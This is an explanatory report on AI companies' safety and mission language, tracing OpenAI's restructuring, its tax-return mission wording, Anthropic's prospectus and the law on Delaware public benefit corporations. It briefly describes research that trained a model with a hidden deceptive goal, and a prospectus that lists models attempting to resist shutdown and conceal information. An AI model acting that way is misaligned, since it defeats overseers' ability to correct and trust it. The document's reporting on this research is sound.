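# Safety and mission language in AI companies, and whether enforceable governance backs it

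## What do companies mean by safety, mission and alignment?

OpenAI and Anthropic are San Francisco companies that develop the large AI models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both sell access to their models, and both declare a purpose other than making money. A company's mission is that declared purpose, whether it appears in a legal document or only on a website. When either company changes its ownership, reorganises a team or starts a new line of business, its executives often say the change is good for the mission, for safety, or for both. To judge such a claim, readers need to know what the words mean, because AI companies use "alignment" in at least three ways and "safety" in about as many.

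OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped the profits investors and employees could take. It also rephrased its mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do. In the October 2025 recapitalisation, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%.

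Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. They set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation (PBC) and in 2023 the company added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and now elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and the share sale and a private placement together raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

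### Alignment of models, of decisions and of people

AI researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers or users intend. Definitions for lay readers differ. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* defines alignment as AI systems doing what people ask of them. WGCU's definition adds that they should be harmless and fit human values. These definitions conflict when a user asks for help with a poison, because an obedient model would help and a harmless one would refuse.

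Researchers can run experiments on model alignment, whichever definition they prefer. Vox described one from 2023, in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was building a version of Claude with a goal that users knew about (give helpful answers) and a hidden one (use the word "paperclip" as often as possible). He wanted to test whether standard training would remove the deception. Failures of model alignment also have symptoms that an observer could in principle detect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for investors before its share sale, lists attempts to "resist shutdown" and to conceal information.

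Mission alignment is the claim that an organisation's decisions serve its declared mission. Experiments like Hubinger's can't settle that claim, which depends heavily on how one reads the mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created a team with this name in 2024 to promote its stated mission, then dissolved it and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Panda (2026) relayed the news that February in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Achiam's exit from the company among departures from "safety and alignment teams". A reader who knew only the technical meaning of alignment would conclude that Achiam had led a group working on the behaviour of models, although by Platformer's account its job was to promote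 the mission.

People can also be aligned with their leaders or with whoever appoints them. When Anthropic announced its trust, it noted that companies often pay directors in stock, which "helps to align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders". OpenAI's staff plainly aligned themselves with their chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him in November 2023. Time recounted that employees, who held valuable equity, joined Microsoft and venture capitalists in a campaign for his return, and he was back five days later. The employees' support does not show whether his return served the mission, since loyalty, belief in the mission and the value of their shares could each have led them to want him back.

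Companies also mix these meanings within a single document. In the letter announcing that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control of the business, Altman cited "the alignment research we have done" as part of the company's record (OpenAI, 2025). The letter was about corporate structure, but this phrase referred to research on models.

### "This change is aligned with our mission"

OpenAI's advertising plans show why it matters which meaning a company chooses. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles, beginning with "Mission alignment": "our pursuit of advertising is always in support of that mission".

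If "aligned" had its technical sense here, the sentence would commit OpenAI to a model that behaves as users intend even when an advertiser is paying. OpenAI makes this promise under a different heading, "Answer independence", where it states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders could check this at least in part by asking ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the answers.

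OpenAI clearly meant the sentence as a claim about the decision, and read that way it depends on four further claims. Advertising has to bring in money, the money has to pay for free and cheap access, wider access has to benefit humanity, and the benefit has to outweigh whatever the advertisements do to users' attention and trust. OpenAI supported part of this in a later post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, where it argued that fast and reliable free tiers require significant infrastructure. That is a fair point, since a service that advertisers pay for does reach people whom a subscription would shut out. OpenAI could back it with figures, for instance on how the usage limits for free accounts changed once the advertising money came in. The later claims are harder to support, because the mission does not define "benefits" and the principle describes no kind of advertising that would fail to support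 the mission. It is easier to picture a breach of the neighbouring principles, under which OpenAI promises never to sell users' data to advertisers and always to offer a way to avoid advertisements.

CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, made a similar point by rewriting each principle twice, once as a cynic would read it and once as an investor would. In the cynic's version, the company will expand its advertising and "call the monetization 'access'", while in the investor's version it has a new growth engine that also expands access. Both versions are parody, and neither is evidence of OpenAI's motives. But the original sentence is compatible with both of them and with a sincere reading, so it does little to help an outsider tell which is right.

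The remaining reading is that the leadership has agreed on advertising and expects employees to support it. Read this way, the sentence makes no commitment that a customer or regulator could hold the company to. A wave of resignations might count against the claim, but a contented workforce would show only that the staff approve of the advertising.

### What "safety" covers

Product safety concerns harm to the person who uses the system. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that regular use could affect "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" in ways that nobody yet fully understands, and that the risks to children may be especially severe. Both passages appear in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. OpenAI's plan to keep advertisements away from users under 18 and out of conversations about health also concerns product safety.

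Security means protecting against adversaries, so a company has to stop thieves and foreign intelligence services from stealing its models and stop customers from using them to attack others. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic lists cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as possible misuses in its prospectus, and describes guardrails and restricted access as its defences. Failures of model alignment can also create security problems for others, and the company cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can follow when AI systems act autonomously.

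Unlike makers of cars or toasters, AI companies also use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. This includes mass death, for example from an engineered disease, and the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. OpenAI gave its preparedness team the job of assessing these risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

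These concerns overlap, since a biological weapon designed with a chatbot's help is both a misuse and a potential catastrophe. But they need different specialists and different tests, and a company can spend more on one while cutting another. A company could truthfully say "We are strengthening safety" when it adds a filter for teenage users, even if it stops testing for weapons risks in the same month.

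Readers disagreed about how strongly Anthropic warned of AI's dangers in its prospectus. The Straits Times reported that nearly a third of its pages deal with risk, and most of the press presented it as an extraordinary warning. The blogger thezvi argued nearly the opposite in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, saying that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both views can be right, because the risk pages cover copyright disputes and possible taxes on AI as well as the end of humanity. The number of pages is therefore a poor measure of how seriously the company treats catastrophe.

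### Boards, duties and shares

The board of directors, the small group that oversees a company, is the first to judge whether a decision serves the company's mission. The board's main power is to choose and dismiss the chief executive, who hires everybody else. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and in the interest of the corporation and its stockholders rather than their own. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour customers or the public at the stockholders' expense. Anthropic set that debate aside in its post on the trust and observed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so every way of holding the board accountable pushes it towards returns.

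A nonprofit may earn a large surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to the people who run it, and its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders to complain, the state's attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing that duty.

A PBC's directors must balance the return its stockholders expect against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Descriptions of how strict this duty is vary widely. OpenAI describes its PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) likewise describes Anthropic as required to balance these interests. But Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over a neglected mission.

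The main founding document is the certificate of incorporation, which a company files with the state where it incorporates. Anthropic, like most large American companies, chose Delaware. Its certificate sets out the share classes and the company's legal purpose, which, according to the same Anthropic post, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting benefit.

A share class is a group of shares with the same rights, and a company can create several to separate money from votes. Anthropic went public with an elaborate version of this structure. Investors on the Nasdaq buy Class A shares, which carry a claim on the company's value and an ordinary vote. The seven founders together hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal pointed out that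 Class A shareholders therefore cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. thezvi lists two more classes. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no vote, and Class E shares give employees a say on special matters.

### Where the words appear

A company can make the same statement about benefiting humanity in a blog post or in a document whose signing officer can be prosecuted for false statements. The two have different readers, and a falsehood has different consequences in each under American law.

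| Document | Main readers | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Customers, journalists, job applicants | Usually reputation alone, though consumer-protection agencies can act against deceptive claims and misled investors can sue |
| Charter, in the sense of a published statement of principles | Employees, recruits, other researchers | Mostly the trust of the people who joined because of it |
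| Safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and how it will respond | Regulators, researchers, business customers | Reputation; in California, under a 2025 law (SB 53), also civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for materially false claims about compliance |
| Tax filing (Form 990, a nonprofit's annual return) | The tax authority, state charity regulators, donors, reporters | An officer signs under penalty of perjury, and a deliberate falsehood is a crime |
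| Certificate of incorporation | Courts, investors' lawyers, state officials | A purpose is not a factual claim, so the risk lies in breach: stockholders may sue directors who act against it |
| Prospectus | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Buyers can sue over material errors and omissions, the SEC can seek penalties, and prosecutors can charge wilful fraud |

The word "charter" can mislead because AI companies use it for two different things. Lawyers use it for the certificate of incorporation, as Anthropic did when it wrote that it had amended its corporate charter to create the Class T stock. OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles, most of which Dario Amodei wrote before he left to run Anthropic. Time wrote that it "commits the lab and its workers" to safe development, but it is not filed with the state as the company's governing document.

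A blog post can also be formal. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in a few guarded sentences that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus, and it cited the securities rule that governs such notices (Anthropic, 2026). Months later, the company declined to answer a Los Angeles Times columnist's questions about the prospectus because of the quiet-period rules, which restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares. The columnist found the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the 318-page prospectus, along with the statement "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

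Anthropic was more confident when it introduced its trust on its website, writing that the arrangement would "result in better decision making when the stakes are highest". Liability is the most likely reason for the difference, since disappointed shareholders will find it hard to claim that the company promised a result it had expressly declined to promise. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public on those terms, though it is reportedly considering a listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

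## How is mission language used to justify a change?

From December 2024 until its recapitalisation in October 2025, OpenAI argued for its new corporate structure in dated posts that are still public. The plan changed considerably during that time, but the mission OpenAI cited to support it stayed almost word for word the same.

### One mission, two plans

In the first post, OpenAI (2024) argued for the change by describing how its costs had risen. In 2015 its founders thought that progress depended more on ideas from top researchers than on supercomputers. Donations seemed enough, and the nonprofit raised $137 million in cash, plus credits for cloud computing. By 2019 they had concluded that advanced AI would need ever more computing power. They estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, which meant turning to investors. At the end of 2024 they needed still more money, and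 investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares instead of OpenAI's capped returns. OpenAI concluded that it had to change its structure to continue pursuing the mission.

The claim about costs is well supported. Anthropic, which never had a nonprofit parent, had still raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures quoted by thezvi. But OpenAI's conclusion also assumes that the mission requires OpenAI itself to stay among the leading developers. Without that premise, the argument shows only that a leading AI company needs a lot of money. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it, which leaves room to doubt the premise.

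OpenAI also left a more immediate pressure out of the post. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured. That condition gave OpenAI a strong reason to restructure whether or not its argument about computing costs was right.

In December 2024, OpenAI used mission language to present an old safeguard as a defect. Its original goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and having a board with no duty to investors was an advantage for that goal. OpenAI now listed the lack of such a duty as a shortcoming, because the board could not directly consider "the interests of those who would finance the mission". This wording presents investors' interests as something a board devoted to the mission ought to weigh.

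Under the December plan, the new PBC would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which Shibu (2025) reported as a reversal in *'Our Mission Remains the Same'*. OpenAI said, "Our mission remains the same, and the PBC will have the same mission."

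Within about four months, OpenAI presented two opposite answers to who should control the company and justified both by the same mission. The mission evidently did not settle which was better. OpenAI was fairly open that discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California led its board to leave the nonprofit in control.

The May announcement also ended the cap on investors' profits. Altman told employees in a letter that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world with many. That reasonably explains why the cap might matter less, but it is a weaker reason for abolishing it, because a cap that nobody expected to reach would have cost investors very little. OpenAI had given a more direct explanation in December, when it said that investors wanted conventional shares.

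Altman's letter also gave a new purpose for the money. In 2019 OpenAI wanted capital to build AGI, while in 2025 Altman wanted hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions, to make its services available to everyone. He counted ChatGPT among the most "direct fulfillments of our mission". This claim has some merit, since more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week by December 2024, most of them for free. But if supplying the product is the mission, then growth always counts as progress, and it is hard to describe a case where the business and the mission conflict.

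In September, the chair of the board again stressed continuity, writing in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that OpenAI "started as a nonprofit, remains one today, and will continue to be one" (Taylor, 2025). That was accurate about the nonprofit, but the business beneath it was about to change its legal form and lift the limit on what investors could earn. When the recapitalisation closed in October, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* described the PBC as a form that "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". The founders' phrase about financial return, by contrast, had rested on the worry that the two might conflict.

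### The mission in nine tax returns

OpenAI's tax returns give a longer record, because the nonprofit has to describe its mission on Form 990 every year. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and marked each edit.

| Tax year | What OpenAI declared as its goal or mission | "safely" | "safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
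|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, and share plans openly | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the promise of openness | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, with "humanity" for "humanity as a whole" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
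| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No | No | No |

OpenAI began removing specific promises from its tax filings early. In its *Form 990* for 2016, it told the tax authority that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI had dropped that sentence by 2019, and Willison traces the deletion to the return for 2018.

The press paid far more attention to the loss of "safely". The word had appeared in only two previous filings. Gioino wrote in Fortune that it had appeared in all of them, but the earlier versions printed in the same article contradict this. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 was the first to describe AI that "safely benefits humanity", and OpenAI repeated the phrase for 2023. The 2021 description, which Intellispect's *OpenAI Inc* reproduces, has "benefits humanity" without "safely".

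On a looser reading, Gioino was right, because the return for 2024 is the first in which the mission doesn't mention safety. All eight earlier descriptions mention "safe AI technology". In its *Form 990* for 2020, OpenAI still wanted to help the world build this technology, and from 2021 it aimed to develop and deploy it itself. Gioino also quoted OpenAI's remark that it had "rephrased" its mission as though this explained the new return. The remark comes from the December 2024 post and concerns a rewording that OpenAI dates to 2019.

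OpenAI's 2023 return also dropped a reference to safety outside the mission line, which did not change that year. In a supplement to the 2022 return, OpenAI wrote that the law bound its related companies to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", free of profit incentives. The matching sentence in the 2023 return ends after the word "mission". Altman signed that return on 13 November 2024, about six weeks before OpenAI published its plan to restructure.

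OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 also contains contrary evidence. The mission line no longer mentions safety, but the account of activities still refers to building AI "that safely benefits humanity". The phrase introduces a description of the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024 to oversee how it develops and releases models. Grants rose that year from $2.6 million to $7.6 million, and OpenAI named research on AI alignment and safety among the things they paid for. These are small sums for an organisation of this size, and the return does not state how much went to safety.

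### What the deletion proves

In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, was the first to notice the change. He argued, in a passage that Gioino quotes, that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI ranks its profits above the safety of its products. The timing gives his argument some support, because Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, just under three weeks after the recapitalisation. However, the return covers a year in which the old structure was still in place.

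However, OpenAI had already used this wording in its 2018 Charter, which gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and added that OpenAI would try to build safe AGI. OpenAI used a third wording for investors in the partnership agreement for its for-profit arm, which it quoted in the California version of its 2020 tax return. The agreement said the partnership existed to ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity", and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI had therefore used several versions of its mission side by side for years before November 2025, when it brought the tax return into line with the best-known one.

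OpenAI also had a legal reason to change its mission statement. It wanted the nonprofit and the PBC to have the same mission, and it now states on its website that they do. The directors of a PBC must take stockholders' returns into account, so the company could hardly adopt a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This explains why OpenAI had to remove the financial clause, but not why it chose to drop "safely". A PBC could easily have adopted that word, and the partnership agreement had included the same idea with the word "safe". OpenAI may have seen the word as redundant, because an AI system that causes a catastrophe does not benefit all of humanity.

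In October 2025, OpenAI had also signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) accepting binding safety conditions from California's attorney general, which fits poorly with an intention to escape safety obligations. But at the time it needed the attorneys general not to block its recapitalisation, so the MOU does not prove that it welcomed the conditions.

When OpenAI added "safely" to its mission statement for 2022, few people would have taken the word as proof that its products had become safer, and removing it is equally poor evidence that they became more dangerous. To show a change of priorities, Ebrahim would need evidence of changes in conduct, such as shorter testing before a release or a smaller share of computing power for safety research.

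His other, stronger argument is that without any mention of safety in the mission, it will be "hard to hold their boards accountable for it". Willison points out that the tax authority can use a nonprofit's mission description to judge whether it is keeping to its mission and deserves its exemption. The certificate of incorporation and the MOU probably matter more legally, but critics can no longer cite the mission statement to hold the board accountable for safety.

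For that purpose, the financial clause is arguably the greater loss. OpenAI never defined "safely" in its returns, but an outsider can look for decisions constrained by a need for financial return. OpenAI's restructuring looks very much like one, because $6.6 billion would have turned into debt if the company had not completed it. The clause was already a doubtful description of OpenAI by November 2024, when Altman signed a return that still contained it, so deleting it a year later made the return more accurate.

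The May 2025 statement that the mission "remains the same" was true of the wording on OpenAI's website but not of the wording in its most recent tax return at the time, which OpenAI replaced in its next filing. OpenAI's answer, in the December post, is that "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." Stated that broadly, the mission has never changed, but hardly any decision by any technology company would change it.

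### The mission alignment team

For part of this period, OpenAI had a mission alignment team, whose name suggested that it handled these questions. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the new team. According to Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, chief technical officer Mira Murati and two leading researchers announced their departures the same day. The team lasted throughout the dispute over the restructuring. By February 2026, less than four months after the recapitalisation, OpenAI had dissolved it and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI attributed this to the routine reorganisation of a fast-moving company.

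Axios made an easy mistake when it reported Achiam's exit that August as a loss to the safety and alignment teams. Readers who think the seven employees researched model alignment will group the episode with OpenAI's 2024 dissolution of the Superalignment team, which did do such research. They will then overestimate how much technical work OpenAI gave up in February 2026. The confusion could also help OpenAI, because the same readers would have credited it with a safety team it did not have between 2024 and 2026.

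The team's job was to promote the mission. Testing decisions against the mission is a different job, which would require access to plans before executives settle them and some way to object. If the team had no such role, its creation added an advocate for the mission inside the company and its closure removed one, without changing the checks on management. A company that announces a mission alignment team during a dispute over its mission should expect outsiders to ask what the team can stop.

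### Anthropic's "Company Purpose"

Anthropic had to describe its purpose to potential shareholders, a more suspicious audience. Its prospectus capitalizes "Company Purpose" by drafting convention, to show that each use refers to a single definition, which Axios quotes in part as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The Los Angeles Times columnist who counted 42 uses remarked, with some irony, that the term must mean something important, but the repetition is little evidence of the founders' devotion. The definition does fix which purpose the company means, unlike OpenAI's shifting descriptions, but it makes "responsible" no more precise than OpenAI made "safely".

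The accompanying warning, that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve this purpose, follows from securities law. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must disclose the main factors that make the investment risky. Buyers who sue over a material error or omission generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Specific warnings help the company defend itself: under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts can dismiss a complaint about an optimistic forecast if the company clearly explained in the same document why the forecast might fail. Congress enacted a similar protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. A company selling shares to the public for the first time therefore has strong reason to warn at length.

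Anthropic would have needed such a sentence whether its founders cared about the purpose or not. The same is true of its statement that there is "no assurance" its efforts to reduce catastrophic risk will succeed. An outsider therefore can't learn much about the company's priorities from either sentence.

It is more useful to look at how Anthropic describes conflicts between its purpose and returns. The law pushes the company to be candid about these, because an investor would want to know if it expected to give up profits for safety. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. On his reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to develop better AI faster, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at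 this. He also thinks the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

This is one blogger's interpretation, and lawyers will have toned down many of the sentences he examined. If he is right, though, the prospectus is more informative than OpenAI's posts about commercial need. Anthropic told investors that it has to keep up with competitors to survive as a business, whereas OpenAI told the public that it needed investors' money for the sake of the mission. Buyers of Anthropic's shares could also see from the prospectus how large the pressure is. The Los Angeles Times added up roughly $500 billion in commitments for chips and data centres, many of which Anthropic must pay for whether it uses them or not, and thezvi put the total nearer $800 billion.

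### Display, or an honest change of means?

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a general explanation for why organisations' actions differ from what they declare. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt structures society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy and resources. The structures often fit badly with the work, so managers keep the two apart and avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan called this, doesn't require anyone to lie. For example, a chief executive may sincerely believe in an ethics committee even though no product manager has to read its advice.

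The narrower charge of safetywashing is that a company presents something as a contribution to safety when it adds little or nothing to safety. The term is related to "greenwashing", and researchers have applied it to technical results as well as publicity. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many AI safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a developer could report general capability gains as progress on safety.

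The competing explanation is that an organization can honestly need new means to pursue the same mission. A charity that set out to cure a disease with donated laboratory time might learn that it needs a factory, and few people would accuse it of betraying patients if it borrowed money to build one. OpenAI makes the same kind of argument in its account of its own history.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If decoupling is the right one, release dates, budgets and staffing should stay much the same whatever the mission statement says, and the company should resist outside scrutiny of them. Deleting "safely" would then have made no more difference than adding it. A mission alignment team that promoted the mission but made no decisions would also fit, although too little is publicly known about the team to establish that it worked this way.

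A company that is safetywashing would be expected to describe whatever it already planned to do as safe, especially when using the word requires nothing of it. OpenAI's tax returns are slight evidence against this charge, because the company dropped "safely" from its mission statement when keeping it would have required almost nothing and avoided bad headlines.

A company that honestly changes how it pursues its mission should give reasons that outsiders can check, and OpenAI's argument about the cost of computing does this well. The company should also keep its old protections unless they obstruct the new approach. OpenAI's record on this is mixed, because investors did object to the capped returns, but no one has explained what the word "safely" obstructed. A mission that guides decisions should also sometimes rule out a profitable one. Neither OpenAI's December post nor its May letter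 names a product, deal or investor that the company turned down for the sake of the mission.

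## What makes a commitment enforceable?

A commitment is enforceable only if an identified party outside management has the right and the means to make the company keep it. The means matter as much as the right, because a right to sue is of little use to someone who never hears about the breach or who would lose money by objecting. When OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission in its tax return, no customer or donor had an obvious way to make it restore the word, and the same is true of most stated commitments.

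### Seven questions to ask of a promise

Suppose an AI company promises not to release a model until outside testers have checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An outsider can work out how far to rely on the promise by asking seven questions.

1. Is the duty specific? This one mostly is, since a judge could establish whether the tests took place before the release. A promise to release models "responsibly" would leave the judge guessing.
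2. Who owes it? Large AI companies consist of several legal entities, and a promise by one of them may not bind the others.
3. Who can enforce it? Somebody needs standing, the legal right to bring the claim to court, or some other hold over management, such as the power to dismiss the chief executive.
4. Can that party learn of a breach? The public sees the release but not the tests, so it relies on the company, the testers or a whistleblower for the facts.
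5. What is the remedy? A court order to withdraw the model would hurt. A fine might not. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation under SB 53 is what Anthropic takes in every six or seven minutes, at the annual rate of about $81 billion given in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).
6. Who can amend or waive the duty? If management can rewrite the promise the day before the release, it has promised very little.
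7. Does the enforcer depend on those it must restrain? Testers who hope for another contract next year may prefer not to complain.

The answers depend on the kind of document that contains the promise. The table gives the usual answers for a blog post, a board policy, the public-benefit clause in a PBC's certificate of incorporation, a customer contract, and a statute.

| | Blog promise | Board policy | Charter clause | Contract | Statute |
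|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Rarely | Often | Rarely | If the parties make it so | Usually |
| Who owes it? | The company, loosely | Management | Directors | Whoever signed | Companies the law covers |
| Who can enforce it? | Usually nobody, unless the promise deceives consumers or investors | The board | Stockholders with enough shares | The other party | Usually a state official |
| Can they learn of a breach? | From leaks and the press | If management reports honestly | In part | If the contract gives a right to information | If the law requires reports |
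| Remedy | Bad publicity | Discipline or dismissal | Mostly court orders | Compensation, sometimes an order to perform | Fines and court orders |
| Who can change it? | The company, at any time | The board | The board and stockholders together | Both parties together | The legislature |
| Is the enforcer dependent? | There is seldom an enforcer | Often, on executives for information | Yes, on the company's profits | Sometimes, on the supplier | Less, though officials face lobbying |

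A promise in a blog post is weak by nearly every measure of enforceability, and moving the same words to a more formal document doesn't necessarily make them easier to enforce. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto was not legally binding, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. It described no duty that a shareholder could have asked a court to enforce.

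Board policies are often more detailed than anything else a company writes about safety. A policy can name the tests, the results that would block a release and the executive who signs off. But the board that enforces the policy can also amend it. Directors who don't want to hold up a release can change the rules at the same meeting. They don't have to tell anyone unless a law or the policy itself requires it.

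A contract is easier to enforce than a promise in a blog post because the other party can take legal action, which a reader of the post cannot, and usually wants what it paid for. If a hospital's contract with an AI company required outside tests for biological weapons risks, the hospital could withhold payment or sue for its losses if the company skipped them. But the hospital could also give up the clause in return for a discount, and the people whom a biological weapon would threaten would have no say. Some contracts are meant to protect a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a separate board, controlled by independent directors who choose their own successors. Those directors have since faced Unilever in three legal proceedings (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

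Only a statute binds a company without its consent, and management can't repeal one. But a statute can still go unenforced. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, so nobody else can step in if the attorney general has other priorities.

### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) on 1 August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. The rules for PBCs largely determine what Anthropic's and OpenAI's missions mean in law.

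Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a public benefit corporation to identify at least one "specific" public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, but the benefit can be broad. It can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Anthropic's stated benefit, for example, is the long-term benefit of humanity.

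Section 365 requires directors to balance the public benefit, stockholders' returns, and the interests of people the company affects, but it assigns no weights to the three. If a new model would earn $1 billion but slightly raise the risk of a serious cyberattack, the directors must consider both, and they may lawfully release the model or hold it back.

The same section removes most of the pressure this duty could put on directors. They owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's purpose refers to humanity, but being part of humanity doesn't give someone the right to sue the directors for neglecting that purpose.

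Stockholders can challenge the balance the directors strike, but the directors will win if their decision was informed and disinterested, unless it was so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A disinterested director is, roughly, one with no personal stake in the outcome that conflicts with the company's interests. Owning the company's shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, even though a director with $10 million of stock could lose a lot from a delayed release.

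Damages are also mostly unavailable. Delaware lets a corporation include a clause in its certificate that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. If a company has such a clause, stockholders who win will usually get a court order, such as one blocking a release, but no money from the directors.

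These rules explain why descriptions of the duty differ so much. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) told investors that the company is "required to balance" the three interests. In its earlier post on the trust, Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to do so. The statute uses "shall", so the registration statement's wording is correct. But the post is closer to how the duty works in practice, because a properly informed board can give the public benefit a great deal of weight or very little.

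This latitude does help directors who want to put safety first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors received a very high offer from Elon Musk in 2022. He thinks their duties obliged them to sell even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, whereas a PBC's directors could have taken the public into account. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Directors would have the same legal protection if an investor sued over such a delay as they would if one sued over a reckless release.

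### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Under section 367, only stockholders with enough shares on the day they file can sue over the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs need at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If the outstanding shares of a listed company are worth V dollars, the threshold is therefore:

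min(0.02 × V, $2,000,000)

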